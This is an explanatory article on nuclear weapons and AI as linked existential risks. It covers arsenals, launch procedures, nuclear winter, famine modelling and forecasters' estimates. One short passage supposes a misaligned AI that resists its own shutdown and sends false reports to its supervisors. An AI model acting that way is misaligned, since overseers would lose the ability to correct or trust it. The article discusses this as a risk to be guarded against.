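# Nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence as existential risks, and the case for restricting nuclear arsenals before AI misuses them

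## What are the two dangers, and why are they discussed together?

Nuclear weapons are bombs and missile warheads that draw their energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. Nine states own about 12,000 of them. The United States dropped two on Japanese cities in August 1945, the only time anyone has used them in war. Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work that once required human thought, such as reading images, writing software, or planning and carrying out tasks. No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima, but many researchers fear that more capable systems could cause far worse ones. Since 2023, public warnings have often named the two dangers together.

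Some scientists, campaigners and essayists connect the two dangers because they think nuclear weapons are the most readily available way for advanced AI to cause a catastrophe. They argue that governments should therefore restrict arsenals and launch authority before AI grows more capable.

Much of the disagreement arises because people have outcomes of different severity in mind, and the usual terms are easy to confuse. Human extinction is the death of every person, which a large enough asteroid could cause. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, which includes outcomes that people survive, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity without ending it. A pandemic that killed one person in four and left the rest able to rebuild would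 be one, and so would a nuclear war with the same result.

### Who holds nuclear weapons

The latest annual estimate from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Armed forces had about 9,745 of these in stockpiles for possible use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Of the stockpiled warheads, some 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on high alert, ready for use at short notice, and nearly all of those were Russian or American. The breakdown by country is from SIPRI's *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026).

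| State | Deployed | Usable stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

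Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the usable warheads. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists page since updated with 2026 figures, gives the same world total as SIPRI. This agreement is weaker confirmation than a match between independent sources would be, because Kristensen and Korda also produce SIPRI's estimates.

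The figures vary widely in reliability. The American figure is based on an official disclosure of 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. Israel does not acknowledge having any. North Korea has enough material for at least 90 warheads, but the figure for how many it has assembled is a guess.

The world total of nuclear warheads has fallen far below its 1986 peak of roughly 70,300, mostly because of cuts in the 1990s. It is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The usable stockpile has started to grow. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put it about 130 warheads higher than a year earlier, though part of the rise reflects a reassessment of Russia's forces rather than new weapons. China is expanding its arsenal fastest. SIPRI thinks it could pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would still be only about a quarter of what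 Russia or the United States has now.

No treaty currently limits these arsenals. The last one, New START (2010), bound Russia and the United States. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), each side could deploy at most 1,550 strategic warheads (broadly, those for long-range missiles and heavy bombers) on at most 700 missiles and bombers, and could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. The table's deployed figures exceed 1,550 largely because the researchers count all the weapons at bomber bases, not all of which counted under the treaty.

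New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that President Putin had offered to keep to the main limits informally for another year and that Washington never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister then told parliament that Moscow would respect the limits as long as the United States did. President Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and his officials want it to include China and cover Russia's shorter-range weapons. China answered that the two countries with the largest arsenals must cut theirs first, and in November it was still reluctant to join talks.

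### How a launch happens

Nuclear command and control is the set of sensors, communications, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the American system as a patchwork of over 250 components that grew up over decades. It has to satisfy an "always/never" rule. The weapons must always be available when the president orders their use, and must never go off without that order or by accident. These requirements conflict because procedures that make launch faster and more certain tend to leave less chance to catch a mistake.

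*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the full American procedure. If another country fires long-range missiles at the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Warning teams there judge how confident they are that the attack is real. Ground radars can provide a second reading roughly ten minutes after launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the warning system is meant to draw on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, so that a fault in one kind of sensor should not by itself be mistaken for an attack.

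Officers then bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference. In a massive surprise attack, the president would probably join immediately. Advisers describe what seems to be coming, and the head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, would probably brief the president on the options. Most options are prepared in advance and kept in a book that a military aide carries close to the president at all times. The president can pick one, ask for something different if time allows, or wait. Nobody else has to agree, a rule known as sole authority.

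According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the American coast perhaps half that. Detection, communication and the launch itself use up part of this time, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to review the information and decide. Firing after sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead has landed is called launch on warning. Knight-Boyle points out that a president under this pressure might order a launch before ground radars had added any information to the satellite report.

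To order a launch, the president proves his identity by reading out a code from a card. These "nuclear codes" cannot launch weapons by themselves. The Pentagon's command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and can send it within a minute. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews open their safes and compare the message with sealed cards to check that it is authentic.

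Five crews of two officers each share control of a squadron of 50 land-based missiles. Each crew votes to launch by turning its keys at the set time, and two votes are enough to launch the missiles even if the other three crews refuse. The missiles can launch as little as two minutes after the order arrives, while submarines need about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

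The procedure is much the same when a president wants to use nuclear weapons and no attack is under way, except that officers then have time to ask why. By contrast, according to Kristensen and colleagues, Pakistan is thought to store all its warheads separately from its missiles, and China and India are thought to store nearly all of theirs that way, so in most cases their forces would have to fit the warheads to the missiles before they could fire.

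### Three ways AI can do harm

People can use AI for harm. For instance, a hostile government or terrorist group might use it to break into a warning network and plant fake signs of an attack.

A faulty system can also mislead people who mean well. A program might mistake a space rocket for a missile, and officers with only a few minutes to act might pass the error up the chain of command. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. AI output often sounds confident even when it is wrong, and leaders under stress may struggle to notice the error. He also fears that commanders will be given an algorithm's list of responses and overlook the options it left out.

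Finally, a misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A system assigned to keep a military network running might block its own shutdown, or send false reports to its supervisors, because doing so helped keep the network up. This can happen without an outside attack, and the system may be very good at achieving the aim it pursues. The worry grows as systems become more capable, and much of the writing about it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

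These cases should be kept separate because a precaution that works against one may fail against another. Better computer security would help against the terrorist group but do little about the misread rocket. An officer who checks a warning against other evidence might catch a software error, but might not catch a deception by a capable system that had anticipated the check. A real event could also combine these cases, for example if an attacker exploited a fault in a program that its operators trusted too much.

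### From comparison to argument

In May 2023, hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement includes no claim that one of these dangers would cause another.

Even the ranking drew objections. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today’s AI Threat* calls the analogy with a sudden nuclear exchange misleadingly simple. It instead compares AI to nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight, cool the planet and cause crops to fail. AI, it argues, is already disrupting societies through similarly complex and unpredictable chains of effects.

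The separate idea that the two dangers are causally linked has gained ground as armed forces have adopted AI. Kimball, who writes for the Arms Control Association, a group that favours limits on nuclear weapons, says the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI tools into nuclear command and control. He concludes that the two problems can no longer be "understood or governed in isolation". Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal on the subject from Rome in July 2026, and by November governments were reportedly discussing it too. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relays a newspaper report of talks on a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals.

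Heavy secrecy in all nine nuclear-armed states makes it hard to establish how far AI has entered these systems. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI now contributes to many of them. They add that the working assumption is that AI mainly does support jobs, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and has little part in targeting, crisis advice or launch authority.

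The case for acting on the weapons first can be put as four premises:

1. Nuclear weapons could cause a catastrophe today.
2. AI makes their use more likely.
3. States can restrict arsenals or launch procedures sooner than anyone can make AI safe.
4. Restriction would remove much of the danger and create no greater one.

If all four hold, states should restrict their arsenals or launch procedures now rather than wait to learn whether advanced AI systems can be made safe.

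The first premise concerns nuclear weapons alone, so its truth doesn't depend on AI. It requires only a catastrophe, so someone can accept it and still doubt that nuclear war is an existential risk. The second premise concerns a change in likelihood, which any of the three forms of AI harm could cause. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is science fiction might still accept this premise because of faulty warning software.

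The third premise compares how quickly two difficult tasks can be done. Restricting arsenals requires decisions by governments that are mostly adding to their usable weapons, while the other task depends on technical work that nobody knows how long will take. "Restrict" covers several measures, some of which may happen faster than others. States could hold fewer warheads, slow or tighten the steps that lead to a launch (in the United States, perhaps by ending the president's sole authority to order one), or pledge human control, meaning that people, not automated systems, decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

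The fourth premise makes two claims, and people reject it for different reasons. Some doubt that restricting nuclear weapons would remove much of the danger, because they expect a dangerous AI to have other ways of killing on a large scale, such as an engineered disease. Others think nuclear weapons deter a state that is ahead in AI from imposing its will on others, so giving them up could create a greater danger than it removed.

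## How much harm could a nuclear war do?

A nuclear war could do several kinds of harm, some much better understood than others. Blast, fire and radiation kill people near the explosions, and fallout can kill people well downwind. The loss of power, medicine and trade would hurt even countries that no warhead had hit. Nuclear winter would affect almost the whole world. It accounts for most of the deaths in the highest estimates, but scientists disagree about it more than about the other harms.

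### Blast, fire and fallout

Scientists measure nuclear explosions in kilotons, each equal to the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons and had killed an estimated 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of 1945. Many of today's warheads are several times more powerful.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered from the country's main scientific advisory body, describes how this energy causes damage. A pulse of heat burns people and sets fire to materials kilometres away. A shock wave then wrecks buildings and starts more fires in the rubble. The explosion also gives off nuclear radiation, some immediately and some later from radioactive residue.

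That residue becomes fallout. An explosion at or near ground level sucks pulverised soil and buildings up into the mushroom cloud, where they mix with radioactive material. The heavier particles fall within about a day, mostly downwind, and the finest ones drift around the world and settle much later. An attacker trying to destroy buried missile silos would probably explode warheads at the surface, which makes local fallout much worse. A warhead that explodes high above a city spreads its blast more widely but produces far less local fallout.

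Fallout is most dangerous soon after an explosion. As a rule of thumb, the radiation level falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two days it is about a hundredth of what it was after one hour. People who could stay in a solid building for the first few days would avoid most of the dose, but many would have no such building or would have to leave it to find water. Long-term contamination would be worst near the targets, so fallout alone would be unlikely to kill most of humanity. Recent official evidence on fallout is thin. Ross (2025) notes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that Congress asked the Academies only about "non-fallout atmospheric effects".

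### Losing power, medicine and trade

Many people who survived the explosions would die because nobody could treat their burns or because the water pumps had stopped. The National Academies also expect disease, malnutrition, mass displacement, hoarding and possibly the loss of civil liberties, all of which could spread far from the targets.

Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security, argues in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* that food, water, energy, trade and finance now depend on one another so closely that even a "limited" nuclear exchange could set off failures across the world. If a war destroyed a few major ports and the banks that finance grain shipments, a distant country that imports most of its wheat could run short of food even if harvests elsewhere were normal. Its government would then face hunger and an economic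 crisis at once, perhaps while its electricity was failing.

The chain is plausible, but nobody can reliably estimate how many people it would kill. The number depends on how governments, traders and frightened people would behave, and no past event is similar enough to serve as a guide. Estimates of famine after a nuclear war all share this uncertainty, because they all rely on assumptions about trade.

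### Nuclear winter, step by step

The theory of nuclear winter dates from the 1980s. It's a chain of physical steps, and a weak link anywhere would reduce the harm.

The harm from a nuclear war depends first on the number of warheads, their yields and their targets. A warhead that explodes over a dense city ignites buildings, vehicles, fuel and plastics across a wide area. If there is enough to burn and the weather allows it, the fires merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire whose rising column of hot air draws in wind from all sides. With less fuel or more wind, the fire is more likely to advance as a line, as many forest fires do.

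The next question is how high the smoke rises. In the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and snow clear out soot within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which starts above that layer at roughly 12 kilometres in the middle latitudes, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Because soot is black, it absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, and the warm air carries the soot upward. Scientists observed this after the large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020.

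Once in the stratosphere, the soot would spread around the globe and block some sunlight. The land would cool within weeks and the oceans more slowly. Rainfall would drop in many regions, including those that depend on monsoons. Cold, lack of light and shorter growing seasons would cause crops to fail. People would starve if stored food ran out before harvests recovered, or if countries with food to spare refused to sell it.

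### The famine estimates

The best-known study to follow this chain to its end was published by Lili Xia and colleagues in *Nature Food* in 2022. They ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. They fed the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight into a model of maize, rice, soybean and spring wheat crops, and the ocean conditions into a model of wild fish catches. Finally, they used United Nations food statistics for 2010 to estimate how much each country would have left to eat.

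They paired each amount of soot with an illustrative war. The first five are between India and Pakistan, and the last is between Russia and the United States, with attacks on China and several American allies.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads on urban targets | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
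| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column is the study's estimate of famine deaths, out of a modelled population of 6.7 billion. It can't simply be added to the direct deaths, because Xia and colleagues did not subtract people killed in the war before estimating how many would starve.

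In the 150-million-tonne case, the average temperature over farmland drops by as much as 14.8°C, and crop production falls by about 90 per cent three to four years after the war. In the smallest case, the figures are 1.5°C and 7 per cent. Even a 7 per cent drop would be the largest since records began in 1961.

Countries far from the fighting can suffer more from the cooling than those that started it, because crops at high latitudes already grow close to the lowest temperatures they can tolerate. In the scenario where a war between India and Pakistan releases 27 million tonnes of soot, Russia loses about 81 per cent of its food calories and China about 60 per cent. Food calories rise by about 3 per cent in India and 22 per cent in Pakistan, but these figures exclude the direct damage from the war there.

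The famine figures depend heavily on assumptions about what people would do. In all of them, international food trade stops completely and people have eaten all stored food by the end of the first year. People eat half the grain that would have gone to animals, and each country feeds as many of its citizens as it can rather than dividing the food into rations too small to live on.

The halt in trade matters most in the smallest war. In the study's baseline, ending the food trade in 2010, with no war and no cooling, would have left about 350 million people, or 5 per cent, without enough food. That is more than the 255 million deaths in the 5-million-tonne case, where people eat some of the animal feed. Most of the deaths in that case therefore seem to come from the halt in trade rather than from soot. In the larger wars, cooling becomes the main cause. Xia and colleagues calculate that at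 47 million tonnes there would be enough food for everyone if the world shared it equally, wasted none at home and ate all the crops now fed to livestock. At 150 million tonnes, there would not be enough food for everyone however it was shared.

The study also leaves out factors that could lower or raise the death toll. Farmers might switch to hardier crops, and governments might ration food stores or grow food that needs little light, such as mushrooms. But farms would probably lack fuel and fertiliser, and damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light.

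Some of these wars are hard to reconcile with present arsenals. India and Pakistan together have about 360 usable warheads, so they could not fight the 500-warhead war, and in the three wars with 250 warheads they would have to hit urban targets with about 70 per cent of their combined stockpile. Xia and colleagues highlight an estimate of "more than 2 billion" deaths from an India–Pakistan war, which comes from the two such wars with the largest yields. The biggest war uses 4,400 warheads, slightly more than the 4,012 that all countries now have deployed. Russia and the United States could reach that number by bringing weapons out of storage, but all 4,400 would also have to hit urban targets.

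### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

Xia and colleagues took their soot amounts from earlier work, some of it by members of the same team, rather than simulating burning cities themselves. They then placed the soot in the upper atmosphere of their model. If those amounts are too high, the famine figures are too high as well, even if the crop modelling is good.

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, challenged the soot estimates in 2018. They studied the war in the first row of the table, with 100 explosions of 15 kilotons each, but also simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual estimate of 5 million. However, nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain and snow would soon remove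 it. The effects on global temperature were small and lasted at most five years, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

The Los Alamos team also ran their climate model with the full 5 million tonnes of soot placed high in the atmosphere, and found cooling similar to that in the earlier studies. So the two sides largely agree about what soot would do at that height, but disagree about how cities burn.

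Alan Robock, Owen Toon and Charles Bardeen, who all later worked on the famine study, published a reply in 2019. They objected that Reisner's team had based its fire on a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn per square kilometre than the centre of a South Asian city. They argued that with so little fuel, the simulation never produced a real firestorm. They also thought that the simulation stopped too early and neglected the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses in a rising plume, which would carry smoke higher. Reisner's team responded with new simulations with heavier fuel loads, and stood by its conclusion.

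The objection about fuel is serious, because the amount of combustible material in a city affects both how much soot a fire makes and how high the smoke rises. But it doesn't show that the older figures are right. Those figures depend on assumptions about how much of a city would burn and how much of the smoke would rise, and nobody has measured either for a modern city under nuclear attack. Hiroshima did have a firestorm, but it was built largely of wood.

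The forest fires in Canada and Australia don't settle the matter either. They confirm that sunlight can lift smoke high into the stratosphere, where it can stay for months. But they sent up at most about 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war in the table, and they burned trees rather than concrete, asphalt and plastic.

The Los Alamos result also covers only 100 fairly small explosions. A low plume from a 15-kiloton explosion over a suburb doesn't show what would happen after thousands of larger explosions over city centres. Even if Reisner's team is right about India and Pakistan, a war between Russia and the United States could still cause severe cooling.

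### Where the official reviews stand

The National Academies committee did not take a side in this debate. It did no modelling of its own and gave no estimate of cooling or deaths for any particular war. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how nuclear weapons would be used, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Uncertainty accumulates because each step depends on the one before, so the number of deaths, which governments would most like to know, is the most uncertain.

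The committee set out four wars for researchers to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. It assumed that a country would use about half of its stockpile and keep the rest to deter others. It also wanted studies to include a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets. Its largest war has fewer than half as many warheads as the largest one in the famine study, and fewer of them would hit cities. That's a reason to treat 5.3 billion deaths as close to a worst case. The committee's members urged researchers to look at the "realm of possible outcomes" instead of concentrating on extremes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. They recommended that several teams run their models on the same wars and compare results, as climate scientists do for global warming.

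The United Nations is carrying out a broader review through an independent scientific panel, which its General Assembly voted to set up in December 2024. It is the first UN study of this kind since 1988. UNA-UK, a British group that supports the UN, counts 144 states in favour. Only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. China voted in favour, and the other nuclear-armed states abstained.

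UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says on its page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* that the panel has 21 scientists and a mandate covering the first days after a war through the following decades. They will study radiation, which Congress left out, as well as climate, farming, health and economics. The panel first met in September 2025. Its work was still in progress in November 2026, according to *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) by Pugwash, a long-established scientists' group that works on disarmament. The panel's report is due in 2027. No official international body has yet endorsed either side's figures for soot.

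### Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

The modelling so far doesn't support the claim that a nuclear war would wipe out humanity. Even the 150-million-tonne case, which assumes a pessimistic amount of soot and a halt to all trade, leaves food for about 1.4 billion people, more than were alive in 1800. One of the UN panel's deputy chairs, the Nagasaki survivor and doctor Masao Tomonaga, hopes to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025).

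In most countries, fewer than a quarter of the population would survive the second year. Food supplies in China, Russia and the United States would fall by about 99 per cent. Australia is the main exception, because its main crops grow as well as before, or better, in the model. New Zealand would also suffer less than most.

This unevenness makes extinction less likely. In the 150-million-tonne case, sharing the world's remaining food equally would give each person roughly 1,100 kilocalories a day, even if people ate all the animal feed and wasted nothing. A human body burns slightly more than that at rest, so everyone would eventually starve. In practice, some people would have enough food to survive and others would have none.

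The Australian result is less certain than it looks. The model uses spring wheat to represent all wheat, which would provide nearly half of Australia's calories once trade stopped. In the study's scenario no warheads hit Australia, although a real enemy might target its military bases. The model also leaves out whether Australian farmers could get fuel, fertiliser and spare parts, and how the country would cope with refugees arriving from Asia.

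Such problems would cause human extinction only if they wiped out every surviving community, in places with different climates, foods and diseases. It's hard to see how a war with present arsenals could do that directly. The remaining risk comes from processes that nobody has modelled well. The National Academies mention that spreading snow and ice could reflect enough sunlight to keep the planet cold long after the soot had gone. A collapse of industry might also leave people too weak to cope with a later disaster, such as a pandemic. Nobody can rule these out, and estimates of the chance of extinction by nuclear war differ enormously.

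A permanent setback to civilization can also be an existential catastrophe. In the worst case, survivors would face years of cold and hunger, and most of the northern hemisphere's factories, power stations and universities would be in ruins. They would still have books, tools, scrap metal and many people who knew how things used to work, so recovery seems more likely than not. But it might take generations, and no past disaster shows how a world that had lost four-fifths of its people would rebuild, or what kind of governments would run it.

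If the Los Alamos team is right and large wars also produce little cooling, the biggest war would still directly kill 360 million people, or about 5 per cent of the modelled population. Whether it became a global catastrophe in the sense used here, one that kills a large share of humanity, would then depend mostly on how many more people died from lost trade, power and medicine.

### Why no number of warheads is known to be safe

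Some proposals for deep cuts in arsenals aim for a number of warheads too small to cause a nuclear winter. There is no agreement on what that number is, partly because soot causes the cooling, and the number of warheads is a poor guide to how much soot they would produce. In the famine study, 250 warheads produce 16, 27 or 37 million tonnes of soot, depending on their yield. At the highest of those yields, doubling the number to 500 adds only 10 million tonnes, presumably because the first warheads hit the places with the most to burn.

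The harm also depends on the targets. A few hundred warheads aimed at cities could send more soot into the atmosphere than 2,000 aimed at missile silos in open country. This complicates the case for cutting arsenals, since a state with only a few warheads can't destroy a large enemy force and may aim at cities instead.

Because of this scientific dispute, no one can reliably estimate the harm from any given war. For 100 warheads of 15 kilotons each, Reisner's team at Los Alamos found no nuclear winter, while Xia and colleagues found the worst shock to world harvests since records began. Depending on which team it believed, a government could conclude that 100 warheads were well under the limit or already over it.

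Even with perfect climate science, people would still have to decide how much harm to accept. After a war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could feed itself if countries traded openly and shared food generously, but 2.5 billion people could starve if countries closed their borders. A ceiling on arsenals based on the first assumption would be far higher than one based on the second, and choosing between them means guessing how countries would behave in the months after a war. Even under a ceiling low enough to prevent nuclear winter, a single warhead over a large city could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

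The effect of a ceiling also depends on whether it applies to each country or to the whole world. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states kept 100 warheads, the world would have 900, nearly twice as many as in the study's 500-warhead war. They might not all be used, but a limit that looked cautious for one country could still leave enough warheads to cause a very large famine if several countries fought at once.

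Cutting arsenals could still reduce the harm. If the world had only 500 warheads, nobody could fight the 4,400-warhead war in which 5.3 billion people starve. For the same yields and targets, fewer explosions mean fewer direct deaths and less soot, whichever team is right about how high the soot would rise.

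## How likely do forecasters think each catastrophe is?

Neither a nuclear war between great powers nor a worldwide disaster caused by AI has ever happened, so forecasters have no past examples to count. They rely on their own judgement, on surveys of other people's judgement, or on calculations that combine a few known quantities with guesses. Their estimates range from more than one in four to less than one in a hundred billion, partly because they are forecasting different events over different periods and partly because they disagree.

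### The main estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates are among the most quoted. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 for misaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of such estimates, records Ord's warning that the numbers are only meant to show the right order of magnitude. The database includes a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, in which the median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5 per cent for AI and 1 per cent for nuclear war.

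The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. The 169 participants included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to about two years ahead. The institute later worked with the Open Nuclear Network on a larger study of nuclear risk alone, which Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*

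In 2024, Vasco Grilo, a contractor for a charity that studies how to feed people after global disasters, calculated by far the lowest figure in the table. He used some forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions.

| Forecaster and date | Method | Event and period | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey, 2008 | Median answer | Human extinction by 2100 | 1% | 5% |
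| Ord, 2020 | Own judgement | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Median after debate | Over 10% of people killed within five years, by 2100 | 4% | 2.13% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Median after debate | Same | 8% | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Median after debate | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Median after debate | Same | 0.55% | 3% |
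| Williams and colleagues' experts, 2024 | Median answer | At least 10 million killed, before 2045 | 5% | – |
| Williams and colleagues' superforecasters, 2024 | Median answer | Same | 1% | – |
| Metaculus users, January 2024 | Combined forecast | A nuclear weapon detonated as an act of war, before 2050 | 29% | – |
| Grilo, 2024 | Calculation | Human extinction, per year, 2025–2050 | 5.93 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 |

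The experts' figure of 3 per cent for extinction by AI comes from Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Metaculus users put the chance of a comparable AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 4 per cent, which is between the figures of the tournament's two groups.

The thresholds in the table differ widely. Williams and colleagues set theirs at ten million deaths, about 0.1 per cent of humanity, while the tournament's is 10 per cent, or about 800 million people. Even the smallest war in the famine study would meet the first threshold but fall well short of the second. Ord's category also differs from both because people could survive an existential catastrophe.

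### Which risk ranks higher

In the tournament, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. The experts thought AI was more likely to cause either outcome. However, their nuclear figures come from 13 nuclear specialists and their AI figures from a separate group of AI specialists, and each group may have been inclined to take its own subject seriously.

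The ranking also depends on the deadline. The following figures are for the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity.

| Cause and forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| AI, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were the greater danger up to 2030, but the experts ranked AI higher for the period up to 2050. The superforecasters also thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause extinction by 2030, at 0.001 per cent against 0.0001 per cent for AI. Nuclear weapons probably ranked higher in the near term because the arsenals already exist, while most of the AI risk depended on systems that nobody had built. When told to assume that AGI or something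 similarly powerful would exist by 2070, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction by AI.

Dividing each extinction forecast by the matching catastrophe forecast gives an estimate of how likely each kind of catastrophe is to end in extinction. The superforecasters' figures imply that about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes would do so, compared with about 1 in 6 AI catastrophes. The experts' figures imply about 1 in 15 and 1 in 4. These ratios are only approximate, because dividing one group median by another may not give a ratio that any member believes.

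Forecasters gave several reasons to think humanity would survive a nuclear war. Most of the likely targets are in the northern hemisphere, and nobody has much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. Extinction would probably require a very severe nuclear winter, and the teams disagreed about whether even a global war would produce one. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that participants ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction because a hostile AI could hunt down survivors.

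Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, over four months of debate, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views, although the organisers paid people for persuasive arguments. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the AI figures are best read as a record of opinion before the recent surge in AI capabilities.

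### Nuclear catastrophe by 2045

Williams and colleagues surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. The median estimate was 5 per cent among experts, 1 per cent among superforecasters and 10 per cent among a sample of the American public.

Participants thought war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across that rivalry and four others: China and the United States, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. An arms control agreement between Russia and the United States would therefore leave much of the risk in place.

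Experts in the study also estimated how particular events would change their forecasts. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe, from 5 per cent to about 10 per cent. Taken at face value, those answers mean that half of the total risk is in scenarios where China invades (25 per cent of 10 per cent is 2.5 per cent, half of the original 5). Experts thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but gave such a conflict only a 5 per cent chance. Summits between rivals, a North Korean nuclear test and an accidental detonation did not change the median forecast.

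The clear favourites were two policies, a secure communications network and failsafe reviews. The network would let leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk in a crisis, even after physical damage or a cyberattack. In a failsafe review, each of these states would look for ways its weapons could be used by accident or mistake, and plan how to fix any it found.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
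| Cut in risk from crisis network | 25% | 15% |
| Cut in risk from failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% |
| Cut in risk from all six policies in the study | 50% | 42% |
| Chance of adopting the network | 15% | 10% |
| Chance of adopting the reviews | 15% | 7% |

These are relative cuts, so halving the experts' risk means lowering it from 5 to 2.5 per cent. The expected benefit is much smaller because the policies are unlikely to be adopted. If the crisis network would cut the risk by a quarter but has only a 15 per cent chance of adoption, allowing for that chance lowers the overall forecast from 5 per cent to about 4.8. The median expert thought that spending $500 million on promoting each policy would raise the chance of adoption to 25 per cent for the network and 30 per cent for the reviews.

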